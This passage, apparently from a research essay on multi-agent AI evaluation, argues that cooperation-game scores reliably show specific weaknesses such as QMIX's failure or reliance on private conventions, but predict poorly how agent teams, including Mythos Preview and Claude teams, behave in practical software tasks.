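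This reply holds when the conclusion is about the difficulty the game isolates. QMIX's score of zero in the penalty task is good evidence of a weakness in how that method learns joint actions, even though the task is not a practical use of QMIX. A sudden drop in performance with new partners is also good evidence that a team relied on a private convention, provided the new partners are competent and the rest of the game stays the same.

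The reply is much weaker when researchers use a score to predict how agents will behave elsewhere. Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap in one software task and the smallest in another, although the teams had the same structure in both. Remedies did not carry over reliably either. Adding a team lead substantially improved the Claude teams' use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order fixed about as many failed episodes as running them again. If results vary this much between practical tasks, researchers who want to predict from a hunt would have to test the same agents in both settings and find that those that cooperate better in the hunt also do so in the practical task.
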